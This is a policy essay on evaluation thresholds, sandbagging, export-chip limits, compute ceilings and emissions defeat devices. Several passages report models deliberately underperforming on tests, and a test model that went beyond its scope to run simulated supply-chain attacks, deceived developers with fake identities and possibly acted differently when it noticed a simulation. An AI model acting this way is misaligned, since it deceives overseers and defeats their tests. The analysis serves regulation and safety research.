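A provider that wants to show its model is less advanced than its training compute suggests will need low test scores. A low score shows that the model failed with the tools, time and instructions it had in that test, but another tester might have got a better result. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get the best performance out of a model. If a legal threshold depends on measured capability, whether a model crosses it depends partly on how hard the tester tried.

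### How effort changes a score

Suppose a law applies to any model that can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on a single attempt has an expected score of 30% if it gets one attempt per task, which is below the threshold. If the tester allows five attempts and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score rises to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, assuming the attempts are independent. The law would therefore have to specify the number of attempts.

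Time limits can matter as much. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved every run it finished, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives its median time as 42.6 hours. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures. With the 30-minute cap from the earlier example, both models would have scored zero, as the older GPT-5.6 Sol actually did.

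AISI described its results as the models' minimum capabilities, and said better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them. But parts of the test made the task easier. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, some Windows protections were off, and no security staff were there to respond. The results may therefore understate the models' skill but overstate their chances against a well-defended company.

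A law cannot require testers to find the most a model can do, because someone may later invent a better way to elicit its abilities. It could instead require them to find what a well-resourced person could get the model to do within a fixed period. Fine-tuning complicates this standard, since it can be hard to tell whether extra training has revealed an ability or taught the model a new one. The law would need to limit how much extra training counts as elicitation.

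### Four explanations for a low score

A low score on a safety test may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the evaluator did not try hard enough. The developer may also have deliberately understated what the model can do, which is known as developer sandbagging, or the model may have performed below its ability without the developer intending it.

| Explanation | Likely result of a stronger test | Records that would help |
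|---|---|---|
| Real inability | Still low | Results from several independent testers |
| Weak elicitation | Higher | Time limits, budgets, tools and error logs |
| Developer sandbagging | Higher, if testers get the full model | Better results that the developer withheld, and messages about the threshold |
| The model's own underperformance | Higher, if the test overcomes it | Training records and transcripts of the test |

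Weak elicitation is often innocent. An evaluator may run out of time, miss a software bug, or test a version that refuses dangerous requests and count the refusals as failures. An evaluator may also choose a weaker test for safety reasons. In one 2026 exercise, AISI gave models live internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI later disclosed that agents in its testing had acted against real people and organisations. After such an incident, a developer has a good reason to keep its own tests offline, even if that lowers the scores.

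Developer sandbagging can look exactly like an honest test that understates what a model can do. A developer might choose a short time limit because it expects the model to fail, give outside testers a weaker copy, or make the model behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The most useful evidence would be a better result that the developer already had. Suppose its engineers recorded a score of 60% in long runs in March, and the company submitted 35% from short runs in April. The two results would show that the company knew the model could do better, but not why it submitted the lower score. The regulator might have told it to use short runs.

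Researchers have shown that a model can be made to score low on chosen tests while performing normally elsewhere. If a model might also underperform without its developer intending it, a developer accused of sandbagging can say that it was misled by the model too. Evidence that the model does better in ordinary use would not show whether the developer intended the low scores, because the model would do better there in either case. Researchers are still working on how to detect such underperformance, and AISI has evaluated ten methods.

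This explanation could excuse the original score, but not everything the developer did afterwards. Once the developer learns that customers are getting much better results than the test showed, continuing to rely on the low score is a separate decision. A regulator would then need to know when the developer found out and whom it told, which is easier to establish than what happened inside the model during the test.

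### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a way for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance by other suitable means. Those that sign accept detailed rules on testing:

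| Duty | What signatories must do | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Use at least state-of-the-art methods, and match the efforts of likely attackers and the expected use of the model | Evaluators left out tools, computation or fine-tuning that likely attackers would use |
| Resources | Provide qualified staff, enough computing power and enough time, with 20 business days suitable for most tests | Evaluators had to stop early or could not repeat failed runs |
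| Access | Give evaluators adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Evaluators saw only the public product |
| Independent assessors | Involve qualified outside evaluators unless an exception applies | No outsider took part and no exception applied |
| Reporting | Give the EU's AI Office the results and explain how the evaluators obtained them | The report left out relevant results or settings |

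A regulator could establish any of these breaches without finding that the developer intended to understate the model's capability. It would use logs, budgets and the report to compare the test with the required standard. The AI Act allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer could be fined for a careless test even if it had never thought about the threshold.

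The elicitation standard also limits the defence that the model misled its developer. Signatories must use methods that minimise the risk of deception by the model, and the Code names sandbagging as an example. A developer that made no effort to check for sandbagging would not meet the standard, whatever caused the low score. But a developer that used the best available methods and was still misled would have complied, because the duty concerns the quality of the test and does not require a correct result.

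The standard would also apply to the company with the 30-minute cap if it had signed the Code and its model were in the systemic-risk class. A 30-minute test would not be enough if one of the risks was theft of the model weights. If the only risk came from customers who could not remove the cap, the company would have a better case for testing with it on. But under the Code, signatories should still take into account the version with few or no safeguards.

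The rules on resources address some innocent causes of low scores. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of this part of the Code, evaluators should have engineering support to find bugs and refusals that might artificially lower their estimates. Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, partly because the tests may have missed something.

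Outside evaluators must also have adequate access, information, time and resources. A signatory can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days, so it could not use its terms of service to stop them from publishing.

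In its report to the AI Office, a signatory must explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to its risks when fully elicited. It must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model is now allowed to use more computation per request. If the company lifted its 30-minute cap and this materially increased what the model could do, it would have to finish the new assessment before giving customers the longer version.

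A few of a signatory's obligations depend on its knowledge or good faith. It must test for the ways customers use similar models only if it knows about those uses. It may submit its full report up to 15 business days late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

### Where a low score still helps

The Code gives developers new reasons to want low scores. A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error, and the signatory must have no other reason to expect materially greater risk. The Code also exempts a model from its security duties if the model is less capable than one whose weights are publicly available.

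A developer that understated its model's abilities could therefore escape the outside testing most likely to expose the understatement. The Code reduces this danger by requiring signatories to run the benchmarks for the reference-model exemption under the Code's ordinary testing rules. But the benchmarks are lightweight by design, and the developer runs them itself. Random checks by outsiders would help when a developer claims the exemption for a model.

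Developers have some reason to avoid the systemic-risk class, because the testing is expensive. The chairs who led the drafting of these rules say they assumed that only about five to 15 providers would be covered. A provider that contests its classification must still carry out the duties while the Commission decides, so the Commission could compare the low scores in the provider's application with the results of the provider's full risk assessment. The Commission would normally have no such assessment for a model that is below the compute threshold and that it has not designated.

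Compliance is also hard to judge from what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with the Code's elicitation standard. The practices it records include flexible limits on computation in cyber tests and results based on five attempts in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These details show that a developer adjusted its tests, but a regulator would still need the logs to decide whether it had done enough.

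### The Astra test with its classifiers off

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows why evaluators need to record the exact configuration they test. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, AISI tested whether the pre-release model would go beyond the scope of its task and carry out simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 never completed one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

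These percentages measure conduct as well as ability. To complete an attack, a model had to be able to carry it out and had to go ahead without authorisation. GPT-5.5 might have been unable to do it, or able but less likely to try. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of Astra's full ability, though it shows that the model could complete such attacks under these conditions. To measure ability alone, a regulator would have to instruct each model to attack and count the successes.

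If AISI had left the classifiers on and recorded a much lower figure, someone who saw only the two percentages might conclude that OpenAI had made the model less capable, when the only change was a filter.

Other settings could have affected the result. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI tightened the instructions to allow work only on certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI thought the main limitation was that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

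OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be accurate, since the two organisations used different tests. To compare them, a regulator would need to know the model version, the safeguards, the instructions, the tools, the limits on time and computation, and any replies the model received. It would also need the results of every run, because a developer could otherwise submit only the configuration with the most convenient result.

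### Putting the risk into contracts

A proposal in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* would use contracts to allocate the risk that a model can do more than its tests show. A seller could promise that a statement about the model is true (a warranty) and promise to cover specified losses (an indemnity). In a guide to mergers and acquisitions, the law firm Reed Smith also discusses how to define and allocate the risk of AI sandbagging.

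The argument for placing this risk on developers is that they usually know the most about their models. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, says that in AI contracts generally, the party best able to understand, control and mitigate a risk should bear it. The same principle would limit the developer's responsibility if a customer gave the model new abilities by adding tools or training.

Suppose the company with the 30-minute cap sells its model to a business customer and promises that the model is below the regulator's threshold at any time limit. The customer runs it for longer, finds that it is above the threshold and has to pay for audits. Whether the developer must compensate the customer depends on the wording of the promise:

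| Promise | Developer knew | Developer did not know |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | Pays, and may also be liable for fraud | Pays |
| As far as the developer knows, the model is below the threshold | Pays if the customer can prove what it knew | Does not pay |
| The developer tested the model to an agreed standard | Pays only if the testing fell short | Pays only if the testing fell short |

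An unconditional warranty makes intent irrelevant and gives an honest developer a reason to test carefully. It may also make the developer pay for an ability that nobody could have found at the time. A warranty limited to the developer's knowledge avoids this but rewards developers for not looking. If the engineers never ran the test for longer than 30 minutes, they would have no higher score for the customer to find. The promise about testing is closest to the EU Code, and a developer can be confident of keeping it. But it should also require the developer to disclose every result. Otherwise, a developer could meet the testing standard without disclosing a higher score it knew about.

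An indemnity for the audit costs would work much like the unconditional warranty, unless the parties limited it to what the developer knew. Insurance might cover a developer that did not know about the extra capability but leave one that knew to pay the loss itself, because Reed Smith advises companies buying insurance for warranties in a merger to expect exclusions for known issues. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the tests before selling the policy.

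The buyer's knowledge can also matter. Merger lawyers use "sandbagging" differently, to mean that a buyer knows a warranty is false, completes the purchase anyway and then claims compensation. A buyer whose own tests had revealed the extra capability might be able to claim under some contracts but not others.

Contracts are a weak remedy in the cases that matter most to the public. A customer that receives a more capable model than the seller promised may be pleased, and may also benefit if the low score spares both companies from regulation, so it would have little reason to enforce the warranty. People harmed by the model would usually have no rights under the contract, and the regulator would not be a party to it. A developer that knew the test understated the model's capability could also choose to release it early and pay compensation, if the early release was worth more.

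## Staying below a line in the open: Nvidia's export chips and proposed ceilings

Since 2022, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models, has designed several chips to fit just under American export limits and sold them openly in China. A developer that submits a misleadingly low test score, by contrast, is relying on the regulator not to find out. Some people, including supporters of an international limit on training compute and philosophers who worry about building machines that might have feelings, think developers should stay below a line on purpose.

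### The limits of October 2022 and the A800

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China (BIS, 2022). The rule covered only chips that had a certain amount of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The data rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and chips sit idle while they wait for data from each other.

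Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company left the chip's processing power unchanged, cut the link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. Euronews (2022) quoted Nvidia as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The company would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department first. It later made the H800 from its newer H100 in much the same way. According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia had estimated that $400 million in quarterly sales was at stake.

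The line was formally a trigger threshold, since an exporter could lawfully cross it with a licence. But BIS reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial, so the line worked almost like a ceiling for companies that wanted to sell there.

Nvidia made the chip with the slower link for the Chinese market, and the limit was the only plausible reason to make it. If designing a chip to avoid the licence requirement had been an offence, the government could easily have proved it without searching Nvidia's files.

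The A800 and H800 also show that a developer may lose little by meeting a badly chosen limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and the model's technical report describes how engineers organised the work to cope with the chips' slower links. The limit made training harder but did not stop DeepSeek from producing a capable model.

### Total processing performance and performance density

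BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped link speed as a criterion and relied on two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Many chips can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same TPP for both. An exporter has to use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP.

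The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the revision, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its area is the same, which gives a density of 2.9.

According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*, the new rule puts a chip in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A second class covers weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip falls in this class if it has a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

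The H20 falls outside both classes. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density is about 9% below 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
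| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No, until April 2025 |

The density measure is meant to stop buyers from making up for weaker chips by "simply purchasing a larger number" of small ones, a phrase quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4 because the processing power and the area shrink together. Cutting the design into ten would lower each chip's TPP to 1,580, and the rule would no longer cover it. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which costs money and slows the work.

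Neither measure accounts for memory. The H20 can read from its memory faster than the H100 can, and reading speed often determines how quickly a model can generate answers. Nvidia had therefore given up most of the H100's strength in training while keeping much of its value for running trained models. The omission of memory matters more as more of a system's capability comes from computation at the time of use.

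### How officials responded

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" in a way that let China develop AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). She was threatening to control the chip, not to punish Nvidia for its purpose in redesigning it.

She also conceded that companies had traditionally responded to export controls by designing products just below the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*. She wanted government engineers to tell the companies' engineers what the controls were meant to prevent, so that companies would follow the purpose of the controls as well as the numerical limit. That might work with a few large chip designers, but it would be harder with the many smaller exporters that need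 to know from a data sheet whether they may ship a product. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records and partly rejects one commenter's earlier complaint that the 2022 rule was so complex that cautious firms would hold back lawful exports.

The export regulations already forbade any action "with intent to evade" them, but Commerce announced no penalty against Nvidia for designing the A800, the H800 or the H20. A company could argue that selling a chip the rules did not cover was not evasion, and Commerce never tested that argument against Nvidia.

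Instead, BIS tightened the limits in 2023, saying that chips the earlier rule had not caught could still train advanced AI with military applications. It added a density threshold "designed to preempt future workarounds", according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. BIS also created a notification procedure for some chips just below the main threshold. The exporter tells the government about a planned sale, and within 25 days the government decides whether the sale needs a licence. Officials can thus review borderline products without alleging wrongdoing. The H20's performance was low enough that this procedure did not apply to it either.

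In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 as well. By Nvidia's account, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. These were the H20's strengths, and the two measures left them out. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

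### What each change cost

The 2022 line cost Nvidia relatively little, since Chinese customers could buy the A800 instead. It set the government back more, because Chinese companies had more than 13 months to stock up between the first rule and the revision taking effect. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that they had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including some 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. BIS could stop later shipments but not recover the chips already in China.

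After the 2023 revision, the cost fell on Nvidia. China had provided a fifth to a quarter of its data-centre revenue, but by early 2024 the company put the share in the mid-single digits. The H20 recovered some of that business until April 2025, when Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock and supply orders it could no longer use. A company that designs a product to fit just under a line bears the risk that the line will move. Nvidia's loss was larger than many fines, although nobody accused it of breaking a rule.

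Frequent changes also give customers a reason to buy early. BIS refused to give companies six months to prepare for the 2022 rule because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile. A regulator that expects to redraw a line often may therefore have to do so at short notice, which is hard on honest exporters.

### The H20 and H200 at the end of 2026

In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy for some chips far above the old limits, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for those with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. These limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory. The government was now ready to license the H200, which has a TPP of 15,800. That is nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia had carefully kept under 2,400 little more than two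 years earlier.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the licences cap shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers. They also require screening of Chinese buyers and testing of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States. The US government collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the country.

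Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, although more buyers had US licences, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). China was restricting imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. In August it admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

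Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H20 and the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At the end of 2026, American policy still allows licensed sales of both chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect the policy to change. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that the administration still regards the H200 as the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese customers may buy.

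The newest line concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share computing resources or workloads. Two such data centres with 400 H100s each would therefore exceed the line, with about 12.7 million TPP combined, although each would be below it alone.

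This rule depends on effect and knowledge, so BIS does not have to show that anyone split a data centre to escape it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The two forecasts may differ only in how quickly they expect Nvidia to replace its Chinese business.

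### Proposals to cap training compute

Some researchers want governments to set a ceiling on training compute. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and let them be monitored. The model with 100 billion parameters that just fits under the EU's threshold would use nine times the compute this ceiling allows.

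The argument for a ceiling starts from the claim that nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and that one such system could cause a catastrophe. If so, penalties after the event would be no use. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce that system, but governments can count chips. A common ceiling would also remove each developer's fear that its rivals will go ahead if it holds back.

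To make the ceiling enforceable, the draft would put any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. At 45% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use for cheating.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a looser ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a running system computes at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. The second cap covers computation during use, which the EU and American thresholds leave out.

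The main objection is that a fixed amount of computation yields more capability every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could get the results of a 10^25 FLOP run from 10^24 after about 27 months, without breaking the treaty. The drafters accept this, and would let the parties lower the ceiling and ban research into more efficient training. But a ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, and it would affect scientists who only want to make ordinary models cheaper. If nobody lowered the ceiling, it would fail as the 2022 chip rule did, because developers could stay below it while their systems became more dangerous.

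### Not building systems of unclear moral status

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose a different kind of line. They argue that an AI system with no morally relevant difference from a human being would deserve similar consideration. A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Theories of consciousness differ on what gives a machine interests, so developers may one day build systems that count as persons under some serious theories and as tools under others.

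If people treat such a system as a tool and it has feelings, they may mistreat and delete millions of beings that matter. If they give it rights and it has no feelings, they may sacrifice human interests to something with no interests of its own, for example by refusing to switch off a dangerous program. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore advise developers to avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear. They call this the excluded middle policy, after the principle in logic that a statement is either true or not true.

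Unlike a compute ceiling, which bars everything above a line, the policy bars only systems whose moral status is unclear. A developer may build a system that clearly lacks moral status, or one that clearly has it, provided people then treat it properly.

The strongest practical objection is that this region may be very wide. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues listed indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems that met the indicators. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny. If a system counts as unclear whenever serious theories disagree about it, the policy could forbid much of the AI that companies now want to build. If only a few favoured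 theories count, somebody has to choose them, and developers would have a commercial interest in the choice.

A developer could also respond to the policy by removing the evidence. A company worried that its model is close to the unclear region could redesign the system to leave out the features that theories associate with consciousness, or it could train the model to deny having feelings and never mention distress. Users would see much the same result, but training the model this way may leave whatever capacity it has in place and make that capacity harder to detect.

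Some evidence suggests that such reports are easy to change. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) adjusted internal features of a Llama model that they associated with deception. The model claimed to have experiences more often when they suppressed these features and less often when they amplified them. This suggests that a developer could make such claims more or less frequent without first settling what they mean. It does not show that the model had any experiences, since it had learned from human writing in which people constantly describe their feelings.

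For the same reason, training a model to stop claiming feelings is not always suspect. If the model has none, the developer is correcting a false statement. Schwitzgebel and Garza's companion principle is that a system should provoke reactions in users that fit its real moral status. This rules out making a chatbot without feelings beg for sympathy, or making one with feelings seem like an appliance. But applying the principle requires knowing whether the system has feelings, which is in dispute. The developer's purpose doesn't settle the question, because a company may sincerely believe that its model feels nothing and be wrong.

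A regulator could still require developers to record any training aimed at a model's statements about itself, and to let independent researchers study the version from before that training. Researchers could then look for indicators of consciousness in the system's structure, which would remain even if the model had been trained to deny being conscious. Developers now have little legal reason to hide such signs, since no major jurisdiction protects AI systems on the ground that they might be conscious. They would have a reason if a law restricted how a company could use or delete such systems.

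### When the aim of staying below matters

A ceiling requires every developer to aim to stay below it. A planning memo that begins with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would be good evidence that a developer was taking the treaty seriously. A developer that stayed under the ceiling by luck would be more worrying, because its next run might cross it. The excluded middle policy also requires developers to deliberately avoid the unclear region, though they may stay either above or below it.

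Aiming to stay below a trigger threshold should be treated as neutral as long as the product really is below it and the regulator can see what the product is. BIS could read the A800's specifications and change the rule. Punishing Nvidia for its purpose would also have been odd, because the rule invited companies to sell China weaker chips and the A800 was slightly weaker. The company with the 30-minute cap would be in a similar position if it gave the regulator its scores with and without the cap. The regulator could then decide which score should count.

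An actor's aim counts against them when they leave the regulated thing as it was and change only what the regulator can see. A regulator cannot stop someone who smuggles H100s under a false label by moving the line, because it is working from false information. Proof of purpose then helps to show that the false information was deliberate. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, complained of smuggling and remote-access workarounds in the same sentence (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The two call for different responses, because smuggling was always illegal, whereas renting chips abroad was a gap that the government could close with a new rule, and had just closed in part. Nvidia's co-founder similarly wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that the government sets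 policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

That division of labour works only if the government can act in time. The A800 was on sale for about a year before the revised rule stopped it, and a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. Where harm could be that quick and irreversible, legislators have a better case for an anti-circumvention clause that also covers open conduct. They could also copy the 25-day notice for chips just below the line, which gives officials time to object before a sale without having to prove why the company chose its design.

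## Volkswagen and the law of defeat devices

From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. People who write about AI evaluations often cite the case because a developer could similarly make a model behave differently under test. Nvidia sold its A800 with an open data sheet, but Volkswagen hid from regulators how its cars behaved on the road. Lawmakers had already banned software like Volkswagen's, which they called a "defeat device", and courts have since spent years working out what the term covers.

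### How the software worked and how researchers exposed it

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm health and form most readily when fuel burns hot with plenty of oxygen. Exhaust gas recirculation reduces NOx by feeding part of the exhaust back into the engine through a valve. The recycled gas contains little oxygen and lowers the combustion temperature. It also tends to increase soot and fuel consumption, so a manufacturer has a reason to recirculate less outside emissions tests.

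In an official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the cars' software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017), an analysis of the code, found that the software also compared the distance driven with the distance expected in a test. If the readings matched a test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the car switched to a dirtier road setting.

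In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (2026), Lady Justice Cockerill summarises evidence from a French criminal case that apparently concerned the same Volkswagen engine. An expert in that case estimated that using the test setting on the road would have cut NOx by about half in city traffic, but would probably have raised carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide by about 5%.

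A team at West Virginia University found the difference almost by accident. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid the team to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the roads or the equipment were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

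These results did not show what caused the effect, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's regulator retested them and found little improvement. In 2015 the American regulators refused to approve the next year's diesel models until Volkswagen explained the gap. The company admitted in September that it had installed a defeat device. The regulators did not have to prove Volkswagen's intent, because the company could not sell the new models without their approval.

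Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Nearly 600,000 cars were affected in the United States, including some with a larger engine, and the EPA put their emissions at up to 40 times the limit. The French investigators measured emissions of up to 3.6 times the values recorded at approval. The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because the American limit was about four times as strict as the European one.

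Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly to buy back or repair cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and about $1.5 billion in civil penalties. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. By July 2022, refits, fines and legal costs had exceeded €32 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022).

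### The American definition and its exceptions

American law defines an auxiliary emission control device broadly, as any element of a vehicle's design that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or gear in order to switch or adjust part of the emission controls. Most such devices are lawful. Under the rule for heavy vehicles, in eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, one is a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in "normal vehicle operation and use". The definition for passenger cars has the same wording.

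This is an effects test. The regulator has to show that the device weakens the controls in ordinary driving, but not that the manufacturer wanted to fool anyone. The exceptions cover devices that have an acceptable explanation.

A device is exempt if the official test substantially includes the conditions in which it operates. For example, if the software reduces recirculation during hard acceleration and the test contains plenty of hard acceleration, the extra NOx appears in the car's result and the manufacturer gains no hidden advantage. Volkswagen could not use this exception, because its software reduced the controls only when it detected that the test was not running.

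The manufacturer can also justify a defeat device as necessary to protect the vehicle against damage or accident. Software that briefly cuts exhaust gas recirculation to stop an engine from failing at speed could qualify. Manufacturers rely on this exception most, and its breadth depends on how much wear counts as damage.

Another exception covers devices that do only what is needed to start the engine. Regulators can set this boundary differently for different vehicles. The motorcycle rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 86.409-78*, extends the exception to warming up and applies only to normal urban driving.

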